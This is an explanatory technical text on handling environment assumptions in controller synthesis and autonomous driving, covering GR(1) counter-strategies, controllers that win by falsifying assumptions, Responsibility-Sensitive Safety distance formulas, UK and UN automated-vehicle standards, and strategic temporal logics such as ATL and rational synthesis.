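2. It adds every state from which the system can reach this set in one round, whatever the environment does.
3. It also adds states in which the system can hold out while one of the conditions pᵢ is false.
4. It repeats this for every goal and discards states from which the system could reach one goal but not go on to the next.
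5. It stops when nothing changes.

A car cannot force its way forward when the strip ahead is blocked, so only step 3 makes its position winning. The car can wait, and the assumption guarantees that the wait will end.

This takes on the order of mnN² operations on sets of states, where N is the number of possible states. The method avoids both exponential translations because the user writes the specification in simple pieces that are already deterministic. N still doubles with every yes-or-no variable. The first version of the forklift in Maoz and Ringert's *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) used 23 such variables, which makes about 8.4 million states. With six conditions on the environment and three goals, mnN² is about 1.3 quadrillion. Yet an ordinary laptop found a controller in about two seconds, so the formula can greatly overestimate the work needed in practice.

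GR(1) can't express everything in linear temporal logic, but Maoz and Ringert translated 52 of 55 commonly used specification patterns into it. *Spectra* (2019) presents a language for writing GR(1) specifications. According to *INPROVF* (2025), software can derive parts of a robot's specification from a description of its workspace, such as the constraint that an object cannot be in two places at once.

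### Finding the missing assumption

When a specification is unrealisable, a synthesis tool can compute a winning strategy for the environment, called a counter-strategy. Engineers can study it to find which environment moves they forgot to rule out.

Maoz and Ringert worked with a second version of the forklift, whose controller orders the fork up or down and waits for the motor to acknowledge that it has finished. They assumed that an acknowledgement comes only when the controller is waiting for one, but the tool still reported that the specification was unrealisable. The counter-strategy had 3,735 states, and the code for stepping through it was too big to compile, so they traced it by hand in a text printout. They found that the motor could acknowledge the same lift twice in a row. The first acknowledgement changed the record of the cargo from "not loaded" to "loaded", and the second changed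 it back. They strengthened the assumption to rule this out.

A program can automate part of this search. In the market square, the crowd wins by blocking the way in every round. The program looks for a formula of a permitted shape, such as □◇clear, that is false on every trajectory this counter-strategy can produce. It adds the formula to the assumptions and checks the specification again. If the environment still wins, the program repeats the process with the new counter-strategy. Maoz and Ringert cite work by Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) on refining GR(1) specifications with counter-strategies.

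However, a program of this kind only finds what would have to be true for the system to win, and somebody still has to check whether it is true. Maoz and Ringert assumed at first that turning the forklift would clear its distance sensor at the next step. They found nothing wrong when they inspected the resulting controller, but in a corner of the real room, the forklift turned away from one wall, faced another and stopped. They then assumed only that turning would eventually clear the sensor, and the forklift turned once and waited for the obstacle to disappear.

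### How little to assume

A weaker assumption holds in more situations, so a guarantee that depends on it is more useful. An assumption is minimal if no weaker one would let the system win. For a single crossing of the square, □◇clear is stronger than necessary, because five clear rounds are enough. If the assumption allowed a sequence with only four clear rounds, the crowd could choose it and win. For a car that crosses back and forth forever, □◇clear is minimal.

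Besides being weak, an assumption has to describe something that the environment can bring about on its own. Assuming "the car gets across" would make the second guarantee trivially realisable, because the implication would have the same statement on both sides.

An assumption can also be minimal and still exclude situations in which the car could have succeeded. Suppose the car has to choose between an east lane and a west lane before it can see either, and cannot switch later. Assuming that the east lane eventually clears guarantees that a car choosing east will get across. This assumption is minimal because any weaker one would allow a case in which the east lane stays blocked and another in which the west lane does, so neither choice would be guaranteed to succeed. But it excludes the case in which only the west lane clears, where a car that chose west would have got across.

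An assumption is permissive if it excludes no trajectory on which the system would have met its guarantees. "The lane that the car has chosen eventually clears" is permissive and still enough for the car to win. It also implies something different about the people in the square, that they respond to what the car does.

### Winning by making the assumption false

A system can satisfy its specification by making an assumption false, as the car in the earlier example does by driving at people. Under the assumption □◇clear, the car could park across the shoppers' only way out, so that the way never clears. It would then satisfy its specification without ever getting across.

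Synthesis tools regularly produce strategies that avoid the system's obligations by making an assumption fail. Maoz and Ringert had assumed that a forklift would eventually leave a station if it drove forward, and that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift stood still. In some cases the forklift stopped and never moved again. They traced the cause through a controller with 80 states. If the forklift had driven forward and was still at the station one step later, it stopped for good. The sensor's reading then could not change, so the environment could never move the forklift off the station as the first assumption required. Because that assumption was broken, the forklift no longer had to deliver anything.

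They consider this problem possibly worse than unrealisability, because an unrealisable specification at least produces an error message. Here the synthesis tool delivers a controller, and the fault appears only in testing or in use. They developed a tool that finds a smallest set of assumptions that the system can defeat. Engineers can also write assumptions with an exception. In the finished forklift specification, backing away or turning eventually clears the sensors *unless* the forklift stops or drives forward, so stopping no longer falsifies the assumption.

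Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, keep the assumptions unchanged and change which strategies count as solutions. Their example is a maze with three columns and two rows, where walls force two robots to pass through the middle column. One robot must repeatedly visit the upper left and lower right corners. The other, which the designer does not control, must repeatedly visit the remaining two corners. The designer assumes that the second robot keeps visiting its corners, which means it can never block the middle permanently.

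The first robot is meant to wait until the second is out of the way and then pass. But slugs, a widely used synthesis tool, produced a strategy in which the first robot moves into a corner that the second needs and stays there forever. If the second robot does not set off immediately, the first parks in the middle column instead. In both cases, the second robot cannot complete its rounds, which makes the assumption false, so the first robot wins without completing its own rounds.

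Step 3 of the algorithm allows this. It adds states in which the system can hold out while a condition is false, but it does not distinguish between waiting for the condition to come true and keeping it false. Majumdar and colleagues require strategies to be non-conflicting, so that the environment can still fulfil its assumptions after every possible history. In symbols, for a strategy f:

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A)

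L(f) is the set of trajectories possible under f, and A is the set of trajectories on which the environment makes its conditions true again and again. The operator pfx maps a set of trajectories to the set of their finite beginnings. The equation means that every finite beginning possible under f has some continuation under f on which the assumptions hold. The parked robot violates this condition because no continuation lets the other robot reach its corner.

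An engineer cannot get the same effect by adding another temporal logic formula to the GR(1) specification. Such a formula is true or false of a single trajectory, while this requirement depends on what else the environment *could* have done. The engineer also cannot require the system to ensure both the assumption and the guarantee, since the second robot might stand still.

The new algorithm has the same order of worst-case cost as the standard one when both count operations on sets of states. In the tests it was slower, and its strategies were much larger:

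| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard strategy | Time | Non-conflicting strategy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states | under 1 s | 46 states | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states | under 1 s | 1,401 states | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states | 21 s | 5,799 states | 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states | under 1 s | 14,259 states | 32 s |

The comparison of sizes in the table is misleading because every standard strategy blocks the other robot, and parking in its way takes few states. Majumdar and colleagues also tested mazes in which the second robot could jump over the first, which made blocking impossible. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard strategy then had 3,926 states and the non-conflicting strategy had 6,000.

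Their remedy ensures only that the environment has at least one way to keep its assumptions, and the real environment may be unable to use it. If the second robot has to return to its starting corner to recharge before going to the other corner, the first robot may block its path, even though the first robot's strategy is formally non-conflicting. In the square, a car might leave the shoppers a way out that only an athletic person could use.

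In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues assessed the approaches available by 2014 against four goals and argued that each fell short on at least one. Some later approaches give the environment its own goals and look for an equilibrium.

### After an assumption fails

The same logic causes trouble when the environment breaks an assumption on its own. The second version of the forklift took sensor readings while moving, which made them less reliable. Once, the sensor reported a station that was not there. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading showed no station. This broke the assumption that the reading does not change while the forklift stands still, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping.

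Another, more dangerous failure occurred when an unsteady distance sensor reported more than two low obstacles between stations. The specification assumed that the forklift would meet at most two, and once that assumption failed, the forklift kept driving forward and no longer stopped for obstacles. "Do not run into obstacles" was the first requirement on the list, but the controller guaranteed it only while the assumption held.

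The wording of the specification affects how much goes wrong. Let A be the assumption that at least one round in every block of 20 seconds is clear, and suppose the car has this specification:

A → (□(move → clear) ∧ ◇[0,120] across)

If the way stays blocked for a whole block, A is false for good. The formula is then true whatever the car does next, including driving into the crowd. An engineer can avoid this by taking the safety rule out of the implication:

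□(move → clear) ∧ (A → ◇[0,120] across)

The car can always keep the first part by waiting, so that part needs no assumption. If A fails, only the deadline lapses. The vaguer assumption □◇clear would have been safer in the original formula. No finite wait can prove it false, because a way blocked for a year might still clear tomorrow. A car that drove into the crowd would therefore risk breaking its guarantee while the assumption still held.

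Some safety rules can't be guaranteed without assumptions about other agents. If somebody steps in front of the car after it has set off, it may be unable to avoid a collision, and the most it can guarantee is to brake. The engineer then has to specify how much the system should still deliver after a failure. Maoz and Ringert report that Ehlers and Topcu (2014) suggested controllers that tolerate a fixed number of violations of the rules for the environment's steps. The car's deadline already allows some tolerance of this kind, because the car needs at most 100 seconds if A holds. It can therefore miss one block of 20 seconds and still be across within 120. If the deadline were 140 seconds, it could miss two.

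A fixed tolerance helps with brief sensor errors but not with a lasting change. If the square has become busier for good, the assumption is out of date and somebody has to replace it. The work by Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel mentioned earlier addresses this case by weakening guarantees after an assumption fails. *INPROVF* uses language models to repair robot controllers after assumptions are violated. The machine also needs a safe action during the repair. A car can stop at the edge of the square, but a drone has to keep flying or land.

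### Contracts between machines

When several machines share a space, engineers can write a contract for each machine that sets out what the machine assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. One machine's guarantee then serves as another's assumption. Sogokon and colleagues report that Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia argue that specifications for autonomous vehicles need assumptions about the environment as part of such a contract.

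Contracts also make the mathematics easier. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether any group of programs can together satisfy a temporal specification, even if each program has only finitely many states. Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler point out that one can still list candidate programs and check them one by one, but a program with k states has on the order of 2 to the power of k² possible transition relations, which is about 33 million for five states. If each machine has a contract, the engineer can solve a separate two-player game for each machine, treating the others as part of its environment.

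Contracts that depend on each other can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose a car and a delivery robot meet in a gap between two stalls that is too narrow for both. The car's contract is that if the robot eventually backs out, the car will eventually back out too. The robot's contract is the same with the roles reversed. If both stay put forever, both contracts hold, because neither "if" part ever comes true. An engineer therefore can't prove that the machines will back out by arguing that each will do so because the other does.

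Circular contracts work for rules about what must never happen, if each machine relies only on the other's past behaviour. Suppose the car keeps its distance at the next step as long as the robot has kept its distance up to now, and the robot does the same for the car. If they start far enough apart, both keep their distance at the second step, then at the third, and so on. Neither machine can be the first to break the rule, because each may break it only after the other already has.

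This argument fails for guarantees that something will "eventually" happen, since there is no first step at which either machine has to act. One of them needs an obligation that doesn't depend on the other. For example, the robot's contract could require it to back out after ten seconds whatever the car does. The car's assumption then holds, so its guarantee does too. The engineers should also change the car's contract so that the car drives through the gap after the robot has backed out, instead of backing out as well.

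Contracts of this kind suit warehouses, where a few companies build all the machines and can test each one against its part of the agreement. The shoppers in the market square have not agreed to a contract, so any assumption about them, or about how hard the driver ahead might brake, has to come from traffic law or from observing what people do.

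## Assuming that other road users behave reasonably

Drivers expect the car in front not to stop suddenly for no reason, and oncoming traffic to stay on its own side of the road. Traffic law and custom support these expectations, and courts use them to decide who caused a crash. Some researchers therefore require an autonomous vehicle to be safe only as long as other road users behave as society expects, and do not blame it for collisions caused by someone who did not.

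Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gave this view its best-known mathematical form, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying off the road.

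They also thought it hopeless to prove safety by counting test miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

RSS is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The law does not define "reasonable" numerically, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer one precise interpretation. They want it to agree with human judgement, to be verifiable, and to let the car make progress. A car that never changes lanes if this would affect another driver is their example of failing the last requirement. They consider this too cautious for most societies, although it resembles the Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a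 way that makes another driver slow down.

They summarise RSS in five rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively.

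### The distance to the car in front

To keep the first rule, a car has to leave enough room to stop if the leader brakes suddenly. The safe distance depends on these quantities:

- v and w, the speeds of the follower and the leader
- t, the follower's response time
- a, the most the follower may accelerate during the response time
- b, the least the follower will brake afterwards
- B, the most the leader will brake

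In the worst case, the follower is accelerating when the leader brakes. During the response time it travels vt + ½at² and reaches a speed of v + at. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed u takes u/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it travels u²/2b. The follower therefore needs another (v + at)²/2b to stop, while the leader travels w²/2B. The gap shrinks by the difference between the two cars' distances, so it has to be at least this large to begin with:

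d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the follower brakes less hard than the leader. The gap may grow at first if the follower is slower, but once their speeds are equal it shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

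| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vt | Travel at the original speed during the response time | 10 m |
| ½at² | Extra travel from accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v + at)²/2b | Follower's braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.125 m |
| −w²/2B | Leader's braking distance | −25 m |
| d | Safe distance | 40.375 m |

If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 20 metres instead of 25. The follower then needs a gap of 45.4 metres, so the guaranteed gap is 5 metres too short. A follower that does only the minimum required hits the leader at about 6.3 metres per second, or 23 km/h. But a follower that holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating stops with 0.4 metres to spare. The formula combines several worst cases, so a slightly false assumption does not necessarily cause a crash, although the proof no longer rules one out.

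An engineer could choose a larger B to be safe. If B were infinite, the follower would treat every leader as stationary and need a gap of 65.4 metres. For cars 5 metres long, this would reduce the capacity of a lane at this speed from about 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for wet or icy roads, because they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

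The proof that the follower never hits the leader works by induction. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the safe distance, and the follower must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, then must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. When the situation first becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough for this response to prevent a collision. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of this result for movement along the lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The verified model also compiles to Python with the proof preserved, so engineers can compare the model with a driving simulation.

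### Many road users at once

On a real road, a car has duties to several vehicles at once, and these could conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the RSS rules to prevent this. The car works out its proper response to each vehicle separately, each response limits its acceleration, and it obeys the strictest limit. If it also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. RSS avoids this conflict by including no duty to speed up.

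RSS also defines a safe sideways distance to deal with reckless cutting in. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines who has to respond. Suppose a car swerves into the next lane just ahead of another. They were already too close lengthwise, so the sideways distance became unsafe last, and the swerving car has to stop moving sideways. If it does not, it is responsible for any collision, even if the other car hits it from behind.

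Priority at junctions works similarly. A car with a green light may assume that cross traffic will stop, but it must brake if another car is stuck in the junction and there is enough room to do so. Hidden road users are harder to deal with. A car that assumed something was approaching at the worst possible speed behind every fence and parked van would drive far too defensively, so the fourth rule also needs assumptions about what hidden road users are likely to do.

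Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, and the same would be sensible in the market square. RSS allows for a standing pedestrian setting off in any direction. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the pedestrian has a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², so they move at most 0.5 metres before stopping. The car must be able to stop outside a circle of this radius around the pedestrian. With the follower's values from the earlier example, a car creeping at 1 metre per second needs 1.25 metres to stop, so it has to stay at least 1.75 metres from any shopper standing in its path. If it does not accelerate during the response time, a distance of about 1.1 metres is enough. In a tightly packed crowd, the car cannot keep even this distance and has to wait.

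The safe distance grows quickly when people run. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give roughly 15 metres, although their formula and parameters seem to give only about 5 metres. If the car enters the runner's path from further away than the safe distance and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible.

### Every position others could legally reach

Matthias Althoff and colleagues apply the same principle to areas instead of distances. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), they calculate the area each road user could reach, but leave out behaviour that would make that person solely responsible for an accident.

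Suppose another car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, it will be between 16 and 21 metres further along the road. After two seconds, it will be between 24 and 44 metres along, so the range has grown from 5 metres to 20. If the law forbids the other car to cross into the oncoming lane, the prediction leaves that lane out. The autonomous car then plans a trajectory that avoids each area at the time the other car could be there.

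RSS prescribes a response for each dangerous situation, whereas reachable areas let engineers check any trajectory a planner proposes. The guarantee typically covers only the next one or two seconds. Legal limits also stop being useful once somebody ignores them. If a driver has crossed into the oncoming lane, a prediction that excludes this lane misses the driver's actual position, so the software has to add the excluded positions back.

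The market square has no lanes to limit where shoppers could go. A shopper who can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction could be anywhere within 1 metre after one second and within 4 metres after two. The areas that a few dozen shoppers could reach soon merge and leave the car nowhere to go.

### Proving that the car also arrives

A parked car can obey the rule about following distance for ever. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, describes it as less a method of driving than a way of breaking safety down into conditions that people can check. Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues extended it so that engineers can also prove that the car reaches its goal. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains the extension, called goal-aware RSS, which uses statements of this form:

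{A} α {B} : S

Here α is a driving program, such as "change lanes, brake and stop on the hard shoulder". The statement means that if A is true at the start, then the program finishes, B is true at the end, and S is true throughout. For pulling over, A could be that the next lane has enough room, B that the car is standing at the chosen spot, and S that it keeps a safe distance from everyone. The logic extends Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method for proving programs correct, with differential equations for the car's continuous movement.

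Engineers can verify a long manoeuvre in parts. If changing lanes leads from A to B, and stopping leads from B to C, then changing lanes and then stopping leads from A to C. The safety condition must hold during both parts.

Such a proof covers safety and progress together, but A has to include whatever progress requires. In the market square, A would have to include the assumption that shoppers leave gaps, much like the assumption that the next strip clears again and again. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) adds fallbacks to the logic for cases where the conditions for one mode of driving no longer hold. Engineers can then prove that a car stays safe when it moves from one set of operating conditions to another. The paper applies this method to pulling over and reports experimental tests of the resulting design.

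### Agreeing on what to assume

If every manufacturer chose its own figure for how hard the car in front might brake, "reasonable" behaviour would depend on the make of the car. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour for a set of driving scenarios. Developers have to take these assumptions into account in their safety models, whether they use RSS or something else. When one car follows another, the relevant quantities include the front car's speed and how hard it might brake. At a junction, the other driver's response time matters too.

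Developers still have to find suitable values. The working group reviewed research on how road users move, and a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to identify and validate values or ranges and how to update the assumptions as a situation develops. The 2022 edition remains current. The working group has finished an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which adds scenarios and road users, but still listed it as pending publication in 2026.

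The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that a complete system is safe. A car could assume the right limit on how hard the car ahead will brake and still hit that car because it overestimated the gap by 5 metres.

### The careful and competent driver in law

Legislators have chosen a human driver as their benchmark instead of a formula. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

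The draft principles in the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, set the minimum standard at that of a careful and competent driver. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The UK's Law Commissions had also suggested comparing vehicles with a human driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault. That standard is closer to RSS, but the government did not adopt it.

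The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. None contains a number. The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met it. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard of a careful and competent driver was too low. One respondent worried that a higher standard could make automated cars so cautious that human drivers became more aggressive.

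The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The principles are not yet in effect. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that the department would analyse the responses and that Parliament had to approve the final version.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The regulation requires automated systems to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person would. It is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and a United Nations (2026) notice gives countries six months to object. The UK expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027. A companion instrument, Global Technical Regulation No.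 26, will be enforceable in Canada only once Canada implements it in its own law, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Both instruments require manufacturers to make a case that the vehicle is safe, supported by an audited safety management system.

Neither legal standard requires manufacturers to use RSS. UN guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and does not presume that any method is better than the others. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply this concept, so one that uses RSS would have to justify its choice of 8 m/s². The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test for automated lane keeping, in which the benchmark is someone who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

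### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

Sogokon and colleagues report the objection that RSS concentrates on not causing accidents instead of avoiding them altogether. If the leader in the earlier example brakes at 10 m/s² and the follower hits it, the follower has made the proper response and is not responsible.

This is possible because the limit on the leader's braking is both a prediction and a norm. If the leader brakes harder than 8 m/s², the prediction is wrong and a crash is no longer ruled out, but under the norm the follower is still not to blame. The norm can also be unfair. If a leader brakes at 10 m/s² to save a child and is hit from behind, that driver would be responsible for the collision under RSS because they exceeded the limit.

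Supporters can reply that the fifth rule also requires the car to make up for other people's mistakes. In the rule's formal version, the car predicts that the offender will carry on as before, for instance that a swerving car will keep swerving. It then looks for a manoeuvre that prevents the collision, restores a safe distance and meets its duties to everyone else, and it must use one if it exists. The car therefore may not drive into somebody simply because it has the right of way. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, reproduced by Lexploria, contains almost the same rule.

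The reply only partly succeeds, because the fifth rule applies only if the car can prevent the collision completely. If the car can at most halve its speed before the impact, the rule does not require it to brake. It also does not require the car to risk scraping another vehicle to save a pedestrian. A rulebook that gives top priority to preventing harm to people would require both, and under the UK's draft principles, vehicles should minimise the potential for harm.

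The fifth rule also comes into effect only once somebody has made a mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. They allow the car to continue at normal speed. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 19 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would have stopped after 8.5 metres. Under RSS, the car is not to blame for the collision, but a careful driver might well have slowed down if the pedestrian was a child. Under the UK draft, vehicles should be considerate around children.

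Engineers can make a car that uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) slow down outside every school by dropping the assumption that children will stay on the pavement. Most people would probably accept this. Dropping the same assumption about adults would make the car crawl along every busy high street.

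## Other agents as players with goals of their own

People who walk along a street every day learn how its cars behave, and they step out more readily in front of cars that always brake. An assumption such as "adults stay on the pavement" leaves out this reaction. Game theory can include it by treating pedestrians, drivers and other machines as players who choose their actions to achieve their own goals. These players are not trying to make the car fail, but they don't have to behave as its designers assumed. On this view, a specification should state what holds when each player acts on its own goals.

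### What a group can bring about

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, developed a language for statements about what players can achieve. Its basic formula is:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the players in group A have strategies that make φ true whatever everybody else does. In the market square, ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ ◇across means that the car can get across even if the shoppers try to stop it. The formula ⟨⟨car, shoppers⟩⟩ ◇across means only that it can get across if the shoppers cooperate. Alur and colleagues describe a processor that needs access to shared memory. An older temporal logic could require that the processors can always cooperate to give it access, while the new logic can require that it can get access whatever the other processors do.

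The notation also shows how demands can conflict even though a system can meet each of them. In the square with five strips, the car can make sure that it never moves into a blocked strip, by waiting. It can also make sure that it gets across, by driving on regardless of who is in the way. Both of these formulas are therefore true:

⟨⟨car⟩⟩ □(move → clear)

⟨⟨car⟩⟩ ◇across

But this one is false:

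⟨⟨car⟩⟩ (□(move → clear) ∧ ◇across)

The car can meet each demand with a separate strategy, but no single strategy meets both if the shoppers keep blocking the way. An engineer who checks the demands one at a time will miss this conflict. Adding the shoppers to the group makes the last formula true.

In the basic logic, ATL, each pair of brackets applies to a single temporal operator. Checking a formula then takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, although the model usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. A fuller version, ATL*, allows any temporal logic formula after the brackets, including the combined demand above, but checking can take doubly exponential time. If players see only part of the situation, for instance because a van blocks their view, no algorithm can check ATL in general.

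### Giving strategies names

ATL* cannot express an equilibrium, according to *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023). In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Expressing this requires a way to refer to particular strategies.

In strategy logic, a formula can begin with "there is a strategy x" or "for every strategy y" and then assign these strategies to players. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced the logic for two players who take turns, and *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to any number of players who move at the same time.

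Suppose the car has goal φ₁ and a pedestrian has goal φ₂. Let φ₁(x, y) mean that φ₁ comes true when the car uses strategy x and the pedestrian uses y. The pair (x, y) is an equilibrium if:

for every x′: φ₁(x′, y) → φ₁(x, y)

for every y′: φ₂(x, y′) → φ₂(x, y)

The first line means that if the car could achieve its goal by switching to another strategy, it already achieves that goal with x. The second line is the same condition for the pedestrian.

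Strategy logic can also assign one strategy to several players. An engineer could use this to check whether cars that all run the same software would ever block one another.

The extra expressive power makes checking harder. In the worst case, the computation required grows as a tower of exponentials, which gets taller with each switch between "there is" and "for every". Mogavero and colleagues found a restricted version that is no harder to check than ATL*, but it allows only one goal at a time. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't fit this restriction because it compares the results of different strategies.

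### Translating plain language into strategic logic

Few engineers can write these formulas, and English sentences about ability are often ambiguous. Suppose the car and the delivery robot meet again in the narrow gap between two stalls, and the requirement is "each machine can get through the gap". It could mean either of these:

⟨⟨car⟩⟩ ◇car_through ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ ◇robot_through

⟨⟨car, robot⟩⟩ (◇car_through ∧ ◇robot_through)

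The first is false because either machine can block the other, and the second is true because one can back out and let the other go first.

In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can translate English requirements into ATL* formulas. Two experts wrote 1,100 requirements with matching formulas, and the researchers set aside 218 of them for testing. The best small open model translated 46% correctly when its prompt included a few examples, and 84% when it had also been trained on the data. GPT-5.4, a much larger commercial model, reached 86% with examples alone, a difference well within the margin of error. On the 31 test sentences with two valid readings, where a correct answer had to give both formulas, the two models scored only 63% and 68%.

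These scores are estimates because another language model judged whether translations that didn't match the reference had the same meaning. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 82% of a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. The study doesn't cover strategy logic, so engineers still have to write statements about equilibria by hand. A model checker will accept any well-formed formula, even if it means something other than the original sentence, so somebody who can read the logic has to check the translation.

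### Constructing a system for agents with goals

In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) changed the synthesis problem so that the environment consists of agents with goals instead of a single opponent. Their example is a file-sharing network with two agents. Neither gains from uploading, but each wants to download repeatedly and can do so only while the other uploads.

An agent can't guarantee any downloads against an opponent, because the opponent can refuse to upload. But suppose one agent announces that it will upload in the first round and then copy the other agent's previous move. If the other agent stops uploading for good, its downloads soon stop too. It can achieve its goal only by uploading again and again, which also achieves the first agent's goal.

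The input to rational synthesis is a formula φ₀ for the system and formulas φ₁ to φₙ for the other agents' goals. The output is a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent, with these properties:

- If everyone follows these strategies, φ₀ is true.
- Given the system's strategy, the agents' strategies form an equilibrium.

Fisman and colleagues show that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, like ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic. Taking the agents' goals into account therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class.

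However, the agents might not follow the suggestions. Suppose a shopper wants only to reach a stall and can pass a parked car on either side. Both routes achieve the shopper's goal, so the synthesis program may suggest whichever one keeps out of the car's way. But the shopper has no reason to prefer that route and may take the other.

*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) therefore distinguishes a cooperative version of the problem, in which the designer can tell the agents which equilibrium to play, from a non-cooperative one, in which they may play any equilibrium. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) draws the same distinction for goals that a system can achieve to different degrees. The weak, cooperative version finds the best result the whole system can reach in an equilibrium. The strong, non-cooperative version finds the best result the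 controller can secure when the other agents play the equilibrium that is worst for it. The non-cooperative version suits the shoppers because nobody has suggested strategies to them.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Engineers may also want to analyse agents that already exist. In rational verification, they describe the agents and their goals and ask whether a property holds when the agents play an equilibrium. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, distinguish two forms of the question:

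- E-Nash: does φ hold in some equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does φ hold in every equilibrium?

For a safety property, a "yes" to E-Nash means only that the agents could settle into safe behaviour. A-Nash is the stronger test, but the answer is also "yes" if no equilibrium exists, so an engineer should first check that one does.

Their tool, EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment), searches for an equilibrium as follows:

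1. It picks a set of players who will achieve their goals.
2. For each of the remaining players, it finds the situations in which the others could stop that player from succeeding.
3. It looks for a course of events that achieves the chosen players' goals and gives none of the remaining players a chance to escape this punishment.
4. If there is none, it tries another set of players.

The result is an equilibrium because the successful players have already achieved their goals, and the others couldn't achieve theirs by changing their strategies. To answer A-Nash, EVE looks for an equilibrium in which φ is false.

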